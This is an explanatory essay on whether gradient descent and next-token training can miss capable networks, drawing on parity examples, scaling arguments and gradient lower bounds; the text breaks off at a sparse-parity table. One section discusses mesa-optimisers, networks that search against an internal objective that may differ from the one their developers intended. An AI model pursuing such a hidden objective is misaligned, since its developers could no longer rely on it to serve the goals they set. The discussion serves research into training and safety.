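# Whether gradient descent and next-token training limit which AI systems can be found

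## What does it mean for a capable network to exist but not be found by training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers start with mostly random weights and run a training procedure that changes them little by little until the network does something useful. Nearly every large language model in use today was trained by the same procedure, gradient descent, at first on the single task of predicting the next piece of a text. Training is a search through the possible settings of the weights. There are vastly more settings than any search could try, and some that training never reaches may be better than the one where it stops. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

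### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network's architecture is fixed during training. It specifies how many layers the network has, how they connect, and in what order the computation runs. A simple layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias, which also counts as a weight), and passes each sum through a nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of these layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

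Training also needs a measure of error. The loss is one number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, writes all the weights together as θ and defines gradient descent as movement of θ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single weight w the rule is

new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

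where η, the learning rate, is a small number. If raising a weight slightly increases the loss at a rate of 2, and η is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. Every weight gets its own correction at the same moment, and then the whole thing repeats, often millions of times. The stochastic form, SGD, estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at each step.

Measuring the slope separately for each of a billion weights would take far too much computation. Backpropagation computes all the slopes with an amount of computation comparable to running the network. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described it for networks with hidden layers in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The computer runs the network forwards, compares the output with the target, then works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the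 error.

The slopes describe the loss only near the current weights. If an excellent setting lies far away, and every small step towards it raises the loss or leaves it unchanged, the slopes don't indicate that the setting exists.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often whole words. The usual architecture, the transformer, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks with the same structure. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 of these blocks (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). Each block has two main parts. The first, attention, gathers information into each position from other positions, in proportions that the network computes from the tokens. The second is a small layered network that processes each position separately.

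Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. A mask enforces this by setting the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. The final layer then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The training objective is to make the probability of the true next token high. For a text of T predictions, the cross-entropy loss is

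L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate a language model with the phrase "So long and thanks for all the". After "for", their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The true word is "all", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If the true word had been "that", the loss would have been 2.53. At the next position, the model gives the true word "the" a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26. The average of the two losses is 0.54. Gradient descent then shifts all the weights slightly to lower that average.

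During next-token training, the model always receives the true earlier tokens as input, even if it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the model is used to generate text, there is no true continuation to supply, so each token it produces is added to its input. After next-token training, companies train their models further, partly by reinforcement learning, which uses scores of the model's own attempts as the training signal.

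### A parity network built by hand

Language models are too big to build by hand, but a network with sixteen weights is enough to show that a capable network can exist without training finding it. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so knowing only some of the bits doesn't help predict it. Someone who knows two bits out of three, for example, still has to guess.

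Take three input bits and three hidden units, meaning units that sit between the input and the output. Give each hidden unit a weight of 1 on every input, so that all three add up the number of ones. Then set their biases to −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5, and let each unit output 1 if its total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The first unit, h₁, now switches on when the input has at least one 1, h₂ when it has at least two, and h₃ when it has three. The output unit combines them with weights +1, −1 and +1:

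output = h₁ − h₂ + h₃

| Ones in the input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network is right on all eight inputs, although nobody trained it. Its sixteen parameters include an output bias of zero. The same construction works for n bits, with n hidden units and (n + 1)² parameters.

Gradient descent can't adjust the weights feeding a hard on-off switch, because the switch's slope is zero almost everywhere. Replacing the switch with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, removes this problem. With input weights of 20 and biases of −10, −30 and −50, the output stays within 0.0001 of the right answer on every input. So the space that gradient descent searches contains a good setting.

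### Expressivity, learnability and generalisation

Expressivity concerns whether any setting of the weights computes a given function. Learnability concerns whether a particular training method reaches such a setting with practical amounts of data and computing. Generalisation concerns whether the trained network is also right on new inputs, which fitting all its training examples does not guarantee. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats these as three separate events that must all happen before a trained network is useful. Failures of the three are easy to confuse because each produces a network that gives wrong answers. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) lists the possible causes: the model may have overfitted its data, a rugged loss landscape may have kept gradient descent from the best weights, or suitable weights may not exist.

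The construction above shows that a network can compute parity, and experiments can test whether training finds such a network. cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, an informal rerun of an experiment from the early days of backpropagation, trained networks with as many hidden units as input bits, using five random starts at each size. At three bits, all five runs succeeded, typically after about 2,700 passes through the data. Three succeeded at four bits, two at five and one at six. At seven bits, none succeeded within 60,000 passes, although a correct network of that shape needs only 64 numbers, which can be written down by hand.

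Five starts is a tiny sample, and the trend isn't perfectly regular (two of the five runs failed at two bits). The original experimenters reported success up to about eight bits, perhaps because they jolted the weights whenever training stalled, which the rerun did not do. On the other hand, cybertronai chose starting biases that favoured the counting solution, which should have helped. A network with no spare units is also an unusually hard case, because extra weights tend to give gradient descent more ways to reduce the error. The rerun is therefore poor evidence about large models, but it does show that training can fail to find good weights that are known to exist. For transformers, *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that parity is unlearnable once the input is long enough.

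Generalisation can fail in the same small network. Suppose the training data contain every input except 111. The third hidden unit is active only for that input, so its output weight could be +1, 0 or −40 and the network would still answer the other seven correctly. The weight therefore has no effect on the training loss, and gradient descent leaves it at its random initial value. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that if an input coordinate is never active in training, more data of the same kind will not teach a network how to use it. Usually many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and which of them training finds depends on the tendencies of the architecture and the training method, called their inductive bias.

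### What universal approximation promises

Expressivity has the oldest general answers of the three. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough hidden units. Zhao shows how to build such a network for functions of one variable. The interval is cut into short pieces, and at each cut a unit switches on and adds the amount by which the target has risen or fallen since the previous cut. The result is a staircase that follows the curve more closely as the number of steps increases.

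With many inputs, the natural extension is to divide the whole input space into small boxes, but this can require an impractically large network. Ten divisions along each of 20 inputs already make 10²⁰ boxes. Hornik and colleagues also showed that n hidden units are enough to fit any n data points exactly. For seven-bit parity, that method produces a lookup table with 128 units, one for each possible input, while a network that uses a counting algorithm needs only seven.

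Networks can also implement algorithms. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves that any procedure written as a circuit of elementary operations can be compiled into a network, with bounds on depth, width and total size that follow from the circuit. This covers standard methods of numerical analysis and combinatorial optimisation. Transformers can also approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, by a universal approximation theorem that Halverson restates.

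None of these results concerns training. Halverson points out that the classical theorem gives neither the number of units needed for a given accuracy nor a way to find the weights. The 1989 paper concluded that any failure in applications must come from "inadequate learning", too few hidden units, or a target that is partly random. Inadequate learning is a broad category, but theorists of the transformer have mostly worked on expressivity, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes in its review of the field.

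Mathematicians have known since 1999 that a network with a fixed number of weights can approximate any continuous function of a given number of inputs, provided its nonlinear function is suitably chosen. In *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow*, Yarotsky studied whether gradient descent can learn with so few weights. He analysed gradient flow, the idealised version with infinitely small steps, in models that have fewer weights than the number of values needed to specify the target. In every such model, every possible target has others arbitrarily close to it that training cannot reach. Yet he also showed that, for any given distribution of targets, a model with just two weights can be constructed that learns almost all of them. The construction is very artificial, but it shows that the number of weights alone doesn't determine what training can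 reach.

### Two senses of "finding an architecture"

People sometimes say that training "discovers an architecture" inside a network, and the phrase can mean two different things.

In the first, the design stays fixed and training sets the weights, which may then implement an algorithm that nobody wrote. This happened on a small scale in the parity rerun, where one four-bit network learned a correct solution that differed from the textbook one. Two of its hidden units cleanly detected whether the input had at least a certain number of ones, much as in the hand-built version. The other two peaked at intermediate counts and responded to particular combinations of bits.

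A network's weights determine what it computes, regardless of where they came from, so in principle anyone can supply them. In weight-space programming, which researchers at MIT named in November 2026, a language model writes another network's weights directly from a description of the task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined fifteen small networks that a language model had written into fixed designs, without data or gradient steps, and proved twelve of them exact on every input in a stated domain. One checks the final digit of payment-card numbers and is right on all 10¹⁶ possible strings. Another, which computes the day of the week, at first got every date wrong because the language model had set one constant to 4 instead of 5. When the researchers trained the same designs by gradient descent on ten of the tasks, they saw five kinds of failure, two of which they can explain with a theorem.

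These tasks have a known rule, though, which favours writing the weights directly. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an attempt to have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without access to the images. Gradient descent on examples easily finds weights for the same design that reach 96.7% accuracy. The written weights did better than chance but fell short even of the 82.0% achieved by comparing each image with the average image of each digit.

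In the second sense, finding an architecture means finding the design itself: the number of layers, which parts connect, and whether positions can use information from later ones. Gradient descent does not change any of this. It can drive a weight to zero, which in effect cuts a connection, so a large design contains many smaller ones. But it cannot add a layer or remove the causal mask from a decoder-only transformer. People, and increasingly other AI systems, make those choices. For example, *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) has a language model design the network's structure and compares the results with transformers from the same model.

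Training still indirectly affects which architectures are used, because researchers usually judge a new architecture by training it and keep those that reach a low loss. This test can't distinguish an architecture with good weights that gradient descent can't find from one with no good weights.

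## What is the argument that training may miss capable systems, and what is the case against it?

People who say that training overlooks capable systems are usually arguing for something larger: that today's language models won't grow into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle more or less any intellectual task a person can. The argument needs four premises:

1. Some setting of the weights, or some design, would give a network an important ability.
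2. The current training method reaches only some of the possible settings.
3. None of the settings it reaches has that ability.
4. Making the models bigger, or training them for longer on more data, doesn't change this.

To establish Premise 1, one must construct a capable network or prove that one exists, and the network must be small enough to build. The hand-built parity network does this for parity. For general intelligence, people tend to point to the brain, but a brain is not a transformer, so its existence doesn't settle whether any weights would make a transformer of practical size generally intelligent.

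Premise 2 is certainly true but gives the argument little support on its own, because many of the settings that training skips are duplicates. For example, shuffling the hidden units of a seven-bit parity network gives 5,040 settings that compute the same function, and training needs to find only one.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. A trained model's failure doesn't establish it, since wrong answers can have other causes. Better evidence would be a proof that gradient descent fails on the task, or repeated failures where someone has already written down weights that work. The premise also has to cover every way a model could gain the ability. If a model can't do a calculation in one step but can do it by writing out the steps, it hardly matters that training missed the weights for doing it in one.

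Premise 4 needs the strongest evidence, because failures like those in the parity rerun often go away in larger networks. To support it, a critic needs a proof that holds at every practical network size, or at least results across several sizes that show no improvement.

People who make this argument disagree about which ability is missing. Steven Byrnes, for instance, doubts that imitating text can teach a model to keep learning, and Gwern Branwen has proposed a different way to train networks.

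### Skalse's arguments against "scaling is all you need"

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, AI safety researcher Joar Skalse collects ten arguments against the view that companies can reach AGI by enlarging existing models and training them on more data, with fairly minor additions. The post dates from when GPT-3 was the standard example of a large language model. Skalse made it one-sided on purpose, did not think any of the arguments strongly refuted the view, and gave decent probability to both short and long waits for AGI.

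In Skalse's reconstruction, the usual argument for scaling is that people can pose any intellectual problem as a question, and a model can answer a question by predicting the words that come next. Language models get better at predicting words as they grow, so they should eventually be able to solve any intellectual problem. But GPT-3, and even GPT-1, already predict the next word better than people do and still don't answer questions as well. The scaling argument therefore depends on what happens when models predict words much more accurately than people do.

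Skalse uses a lookup table to show why that is a problem. Imagine a program that stores every context in its training text, along with the words that followed it. To predict the next word, it finds the context and gives the stored frequencies, and if the context isn't there it guesses uniformly. With enough text and storage, this program gets as close to perfect prediction as anyone likes. Nobody expects it to become intelligent, because the amounts are absurd. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different contexts of just ten tokens, and the table learns nothing about one from having seen another. So the fact that a method improves without limit is no evidence that it will get anywhere in practice. What matters is how fast it improves, and Skalse thought it unclear whether language models improve fast enough. (A ladder also gets steadily higher as builders add material, but not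 to the moon.)

Skalse also argues that most neural networks are more like circuits than programs, because they have separate wiring for each part of the input. Programs can use variables, so a one-line program can copy any input. Its instruction, "copy each bit", doesn't depend on what the bits are. Suppose someone trains a fully connected network, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The task is to copy binary numbers, but the training data include only odd ones. The last bit of an odd number is always 1, so the network can fit the data perfectly by always outputting 1 there, and it then gets every even number wrong. Weights that copy properly exist, but the training data don't favor them. Skalse allows that attention may bring transformers closer to reasoning with variables.

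In Skalse's terms, the copying network has memorised its task without understanding it. A system understands a problem if it gives roughly the right answer on any input, and has memorised it if it is right only on inputs like those in training. A child who knows that anything times 0 is 0, anything times 1 is itself, and a single digit times 11 is the digit written twice can score decently on a test without knowing how to multiply. Skalse suspected GPT-3 of something similar, because it played passable chess but couldn't solve a maze of about five locations described in words. But researchers had edited a language model so that it consistently placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which is hard to explain if the model knew only separate memorised sentences.

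GPT-3 is long out of date, so its trouble with mazes is weak evidence about later systems. The copying example is less dated, because its data don't determine the right answer for even numbers and a bigger network doesn't add the missing information.

### Would the same arguments rule out brains?

One commenter objected that nearly all of Skalse's direct arguments would apply equally to people. A brain has finite wiring, so by the same reasoning it should be a circuit that can't handle variables. People also forget things, and they can play chess but can't fold a protein in their heads even after someone explains the rules, yet nobody concludes that their chess is memorised. Since people are generally intelligent, the commenter reasoned, an argument that implies otherwise shouldn't change anyone's mind about neural networks. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the related point in *Next-Token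 Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that at the level of description where an AI only predicts the next token, a person only predicts the next piece of sensory data.

Skalse answered that the brain isn't a blank slate trained by gradient descent. It may have built-in machinery for combining concepts the way sentences combine words, and gradient descent may be very unlikely to produce the same machinery.

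This answer works, but it makes the argument rest on premise 3, which concerns what gradient descent finds. The brain shows that a web of simple units can reason with variables, which answers an objection to premise 1 but doesn't refute premise 3. The argument still needs evidence that gradient descent doesn't find a way to do this, and Skalse had mostly analogies. One is that a large enough fully connected network could imitate a convolutional network (a design for images that reuses the same weights at every location), but in practice doesn't learn to.

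Skalse also argued that predicting internet text is a fundamentally different task from doing science or making plans, which the objection about brains does not address. The same commenter replied that internet text includes people reasoning, so a model may have to reason to predict it well. Even if the words are scrambled, a model that sees "= 32 44 +" predicts the missing number best by adding and subtracting. Skalse countered that a huge collection of shallow rules might do nearly as well, and asked whether anyone would expect AGI from an enormous random forest, a method that combines the answers of many decision trees and also improves with more data. The commenter thought AGI from such a forest was fairly plausible.

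### Millidge's five conditions

Skalse left open whether language models improve fast enough. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves*, argued that this depends mainly on the data. The patterns in natural text and images range continuously from very strong to very faint, and a network learns each one at a speed proportional to its strength. If the strength of the kth pattern were 1/k², the hundredth would take 10,000 times as long to learn as the first. The loss therefore follows a smooth power law: it keeps falling, but ever more slowly. According to Millidge, any sufficiently expressive architecture shows such a power law, and its design changes only the coefficients.

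In August 2026 Millidge set out a fuller case, in which scaling works only under five conditions:

1. Lowering the loss must always mean modelling the data better, with no easy minimum.
2. The data must contain an almost endless supply of patterns, from easy to hard, that a network can learn.
3. The architecture must be able to express those patterns, and must pass useful slopes back to most of its weights.
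4. The optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, must keep lowering the loss without becoming unstable.
5. The hardware and software must cope with training at that size.

Millidge thinks the field took so long to discover that scaling works because most attempts to scale something break one of these conditions. Plain SGD breaks the fourth, and large-scale training became possible with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Millidge claims that researchers have now met all five conditions well enough for improvement to continue, but doesn't think that any network will work if it's big enough.

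Next-token prediction meets the first condition unusually well. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a model with every next-token probability right also has the distribution of whole texts right. Nor can a model lower its expected loss by cheating, because

expected loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The entropy is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only if they match exactly. Suppose one word comes next 70% of the time and another word 30%. A model that gives the first word 70% has an expected loss of 0.61, and a model that gives it 90% has 0.76. By contrast, a network that only has to tell cows from camels might do well just by checking for grass. Each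 token can also supply up to about 17 bits of information with a vocabulary of 100,000, while a pass-or-fail mark on a whole answer supplies at most one.

Millidge acknowledges that a model can still lower its loss by memorising or by using surface correlations. A perfect predictor assigns the right probabilities everywhere, but gradient descent stops short of one, and premise 3 is about where it stops.

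Millidge also concedes that training data can limit what a model learns. A model trained on raw web text learns forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns serious mathematics, and reaching rare abilities that way could take an enormous amount of scaling. His remedy is to change the data so that the wanted patterns become common. On this view, when a model lacks an ability, the wrong training text is a more likely cause than a bad search, since a freshly initialised transformer seems able to learn almost anything. Parity is a counterexample if "anything" is taken literally, but its labelled strings of random bits are very different from the natural text Millidge has in mind.

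Millidge suspects that the transformer is only the first member of a broad class of adequate designs, and one of the simplest. Attention can relate any pair of tokens, the layered networks can compute very general transformations, and hardware can process all positions in parallel during training. Each block also adds its result to a running total, so signals and gradients can cross many layers without fading. If Millidge is right, another design from the class would probably end up with similar abilities, and the field lost little by settling on the transformer. The evidence is largely practical experience, as Millidge admits, and it comes only from designs that gradient descent trains well.

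### Does gradient descent approximate Bayesian inference?

A more theoretical defence of training compares it with Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for every hypothesis and updates these probabilities on the data. Here the hypotheses are the functions that a network can compute, and P(f) is the chance that randomly chosen weights compute the function f. If f fits the training data exactly, its updated probability is

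P(f | data) = P(f) ÷ (the sum of P(g) over all functions g that fit the data)

The conjecture is that SGD ends at a function f about as often as random weights that fit the training data compute f. For example, if a network is trained on three-bit parity with the input 111 left out, only two functions fit the other seven inputs, one that outputs 1 on 111 and one that outputs 0. If random weights compute the first function three times as often as the second, about three-quarters of training runs should end at the first.

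*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2020) compared the probability that SGD finds a given function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability, across a range of architectures and datasets. The Bayesian probability was the main influence on which function SGD found, while settings such as batch size and learning rate made smaller differences. Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that the prior, P(f), depends on the architecture. If this is right, gradient descent behaves more like a fair draw from the networks that fit the data than like a search that gets stuck near its starting point. A critic who thinks training misses capable systems would then have to blame the architecture.

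However, the comparison concerns runs that fit their training data, and premise 3 is most worrying when training fails to do so. Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discussed this problem in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives simpler ones exponentially more weight. Lucius suggested that deep learning very roughly approximates it, because exponentially more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. Dmitry replied that what SGD can find matters even more, since a chain of small improvements has to lead from a random start to the solution. Kaarel gave the example of a network that must learn which of its input bits feed into a parity. The rule is simple, and a person who thinks of treating the examples as linear equations can solve for the right bits, but gradient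 descent struggles. Lucius agreed that what networks can learn depends largely on what SGD can find. Dmitry added that a network which already had concepts of language and logic might still learn parity by a longer route.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to include findability in the theory. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that, within a region, SGD settles into a modified Bayesian distribution. SGD favours some areas more than Bayesian inference would because it can't reasonably reach the others. They tested the diffusion account on image networks and on language models of 1 to 33 million parameters, but they compared SGD directly with the Bayesian distribution only on small networks trained on a toy dataset. The two agreed closely after the researchers corrected for reachability, although they had chosen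 one setting of the correction by looking at the fit. Their theory doesn't cover Adam, so we can infer little from it about how companies train large models.

Others doubt the approximation altogether. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives an exact solution in which SGD ends up confined to a line in a space of many dimensions, while the Bayesian distribution spreads over the whole space, so the KL divergence between the two is infinite. This result about weights is compatible with Mingard's result about functions, because many weight settings compute the same function. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) takes the more moderate position that the Bayesian theory has been a useful guide to how structure develops inside networks, even though the weights that SGD finds aren't necessarily the most probable ones.

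### The same argument as reassurance

Some people find it comforting that training may miss certain systems. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed the possibility that training produces a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself searches through options and scores them against an internal objective, which might differ from the one its developers wanted. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives a reason to expect such networks: search can work out the best action for each new situation, so it should generalise well across varied tasks.

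*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post from 2025, argues that gradient descent should rarely find networks that search. Search requires a loop that generates an option, scores it and repeats, but in a standard transformer, information goes through each block only once per forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token). To try ten options in succession, the network would need ten copies of the scoring procedure in different layers, and a copy may be useless until the others are in place. Genes avoid this problem because the structures they build can act repeatedly during an animal's life. Search also takes a lot of computation, and gradient descent works with a fixed amount per pass, so there is no particular reason to expect it to favour an algorithm just because a programmer could write it in a few lines.

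The post's writer has wavered on this. Other researchers had found that a simplified one-layer transformer, trained on certain regression problems, can learn to perform something like a step of gradient descent internally. A commenter pointed out that attention is already close to such a step, and that if one layer's step lowers the loss, training will reinforce it whether or not other layers do the same. The writer conceded that internal optimisation can't be prohibitively hard to find, but still defends the general claim in the post's introduction, arguing that the experiment was a very special case. The writer also admitted overlooking that gradient descent changes many weights at once, so it can build up several parts of an algorithm together.

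A model can also loop outside the forward pass. When it writes a chain of thought, it runs all its weights again for every token, and it can list options and compare them in words. A comment headed *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* argues that search comes in degrees. A network could learn many rules of thumb and use them to guide a short, efficient search.

The clearest evidence that training can produce look-ahead comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero includes a network that proposes a move in one pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) showed that this network represents future moves and uses them to choose its current one, but didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found look-ahead of up to seven moves and evidence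 that the network considers several lines. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied puzzles that the network's middle layers solve before later layers replace the answer with a safer move. Steering the network away from safe play led it to solve 71.7% of these puzzles.

The signs of planning are weaker in language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests whether Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" by looking ahead to a word they haven't yet written, such as "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. When writing poetry, even the large models kept track of the rhyme but didn't choose earlier words to lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cautions that researchers can often read a planned word out of a model's internal state without being able to show that the model uses it.

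Training can also produce search when the data demonstrate it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training on carefully chosen worked steps can produce a transformer that explores a graph. With k layers, its look-ahead is 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps, which is 5 steps for five layers and 129 for ten.

Looking a few moves ahead is much less than pursuing a hidden objective, so this evidence doesn't establish the original worry. It does make it hard to rely on gradient descent never finding search. That limit would also be a drawback, because a method that couldn't build a dangerous planner inside a network would have trouble building a useful one there too.

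### How long would a new paradigm take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common view that AGI must be far off if the critics are right on all four premises and it needs something other than a scaled-up language model. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb he explains in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Without other information, we should expect a process to last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the typical wait for an equally large advance would be nine more years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it would be sixteen.

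These are middle estimates, and the wait could be much shorter. In the usual form of the law, if *a* years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). This chance is 75% when *t* = *a*/3, so there is a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years, and a 25% chance of one the size of deep learning within about five. People who believe scaling alone will produce AGI expect it at roughly the same time.

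Alexander thinks the real wait could be shorter still, because the number of researchers keeps growing and AI systems will increasingly help them. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. If language models stopped improving, Alexander expects the leading companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already have, then carry on scaling with whichever one worked.

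That last step is the most doubtful, because the law describes how likely an advance of a given size is, and even a large advance might not supply the missing ability.

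## What can gradient descent provably not learn?

Most proofs that gradient descent fails, the kind of evidence premise 3 needs, concern parity. They use a harder version of the problem than the one the hand-built network solved. That network's builder knew that every bit counted, but here the label is the parity of a secret subset of the d input bits. The learner sees random strings with their labels and must learn to label new ones. Each of the 2ᵈ possible subsets gives a different target.

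As Kaarel pointed out, a person can solve this by treating the examples as linear equations in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination (the school method for simultaneous equations) then recovers the subset from slightly more than d examples, and an ordinary computer can run it quickly.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d units on the same problem. About 3d/2 units are enough to represent any of the parities. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

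### How little the gradient depends on the target

Their explanation is a short theorem about the gradient. It is easiest to follow if we write every bit and label as +1 (for 0) or −1 (for 1), so that the parity of a subset is the product of its bits.

Let h(x) be the correct label for input x, p(x) the network's output, and g(x) the derivative of that output with respect to one weight, meaning how fast the output changes as the weight changes. With the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², averaged over all inputs, the slope for that weight is

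slope = average of (p(x) − h(x)) × g(x) = average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

The first average doesn't involve the target at all. The target enters only through the second, its correlation with the network's derivative.

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, because their product is another parity of at least one bit, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. For example, multiplying x₁x₂ by x₂x₃ gives x₁x₃, because x₂ times itself is always 1. Since the product averages to zero, mathematicians call the two parities orthogonal, like perpendicular directions in space.

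An arrow in ordinary space has three components along three perpendicular axes, and their squares add up to the square of its length. It can't have a large component along every axis unless it is very long. The same holds for g, except that there are now 2ᵈ axes, one for each parity:

sum over all parities h of (average of h(x)g(x))² ≤ average of g(x)²

Dividing by 2ᵈ gives the average squared correlation for a parity picked at random. Adding this up over all the weights gives the theorem:

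variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

G² bounds the average squared length of the network's derivative with respect to all its weights. The variance is the average squared distance between the gradient for one target and the mean gradient over all targets, so it measures how much the gradient depends on which parity produced the labels.

The proof makes no assumption about the network's design, so extra layers or units can help only by making G larger. It also covers classification losses whose slope never exceeds 1, including binary cross-entropy.

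### The signal at thirty bits

With d = 30 there are about 1.07 billion parities. The variance is at most G² divided by that number, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has a size of at most

G / √(2³⁰) = G / 32,768

Randomly sampling each SGD batch adds noise of roughly G divided by the square root of the batch size. With a batch of a million examples, the noise is about 33 times as large as the signal. Reducing it to the size of the signal would take about a billion examples in a single step, which is about the number of possible 30-bit strings.

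Rounding causes a similar problem. A 16-bit number format commonly used to train networks can't distinguish numbers that differ by less than about one part in 256. With 30-bit inputs, if the part of the gradient that doesn't depend on the target has a size near G, the signal from the target is G/32,768, and rounding erases it. Ordinary 32-bit numbers are precise to about one part in 17 million, which is enough to preserve that signal. With 50-bit inputs, the signal falls to G/33,554,432, which is too small for 32-bit numbers as well.

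These figures are averages over targets, so a network's starting weights could happen to suit a few parities, but not many. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one parity in 10,000 can have a signal 100 times the typical size.

Parity can be hard for gradient descent to learn even when the loss landscape has no local minima worse than the global minimum. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication along a tree and can represent every parity. They proved that every local minimum is also a global one, provided that its weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. The difficulty comes from saddle points, where the slope is zero although some direction leads down. From a half-learned solution to n-bit parity, a small move lowers the loss by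 at most the distance moved raised to the power n/2, ignoring constants. For 30 bits, a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most about 10⁻¹⁵.

### Learning only from averages

A tiny signal doesn't quite prove failure, because an exact gradient would still contain it. Abbe and Sandon (2020) make this point about the 2017 theorem in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, noting that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random examples. A complete proof has to limit the precision of each gradient the learner receives.

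The computer scientist Michael Kearns already studied that kind of limit in the 1990s, in the statistical query model. In this model, the learning algorithm can request the average value of some quantity over all the data, such as how often the first bit matches the label, but it never receives individual examples. Each average may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. A gradient is a list of such averages, one per weight, so gradient descent with imprecise gradients is a statistical query method.

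The perpendicular axes limit any such method. If a query's values lie between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/τ² parities can change the answer by more than τ. For every other parity, an answer that ignores the target is close enough to be allowed, and the learner can't use it to tell those parities apart.

With a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out at most a million parities. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ parities on 100 bits, so the learner may need more than 10²⁴ queries. Even a network with a trillion weights, which gets a trillion answers per step, would need over a trillion steps. A better architecture wouldn't get around this, nor would any other optimiser that relies on the same imprecise averages.

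The model is harsher than real training in that its errors can be as misleading as the tolerance allows, whereas rounding and sampling errors aren't chosen to mislead. Abbe and Sandon proved a version of the result with random noise. If full gradient descent takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps on n-bit inputs, with noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10) and similarly generous limits on the learning rate and slopes, it can't learn a random parity noticeably better than by guessing. The theorem holds only for large enough n. At 30 bits the bound would be eight steps, too low to be informative, but at 300 bits it is about a billion.

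"Full" gradient descent averages the gradient over all possible inputs at every step. Zhao warns that lower bounds of this kind apply most directly to noisy training on such averages. To extend one to a particular run of SGD, a theorist must also show that statistical queries alone could have produced the same run.

### Sparse parity

If the hidden subset is known to contain only k of the n bits, there are far fewer possible targets, so the same theorem allows a much stronger signal.

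| Hidden subset | Possible targets | Typical signal, at most |
|---|---|---|
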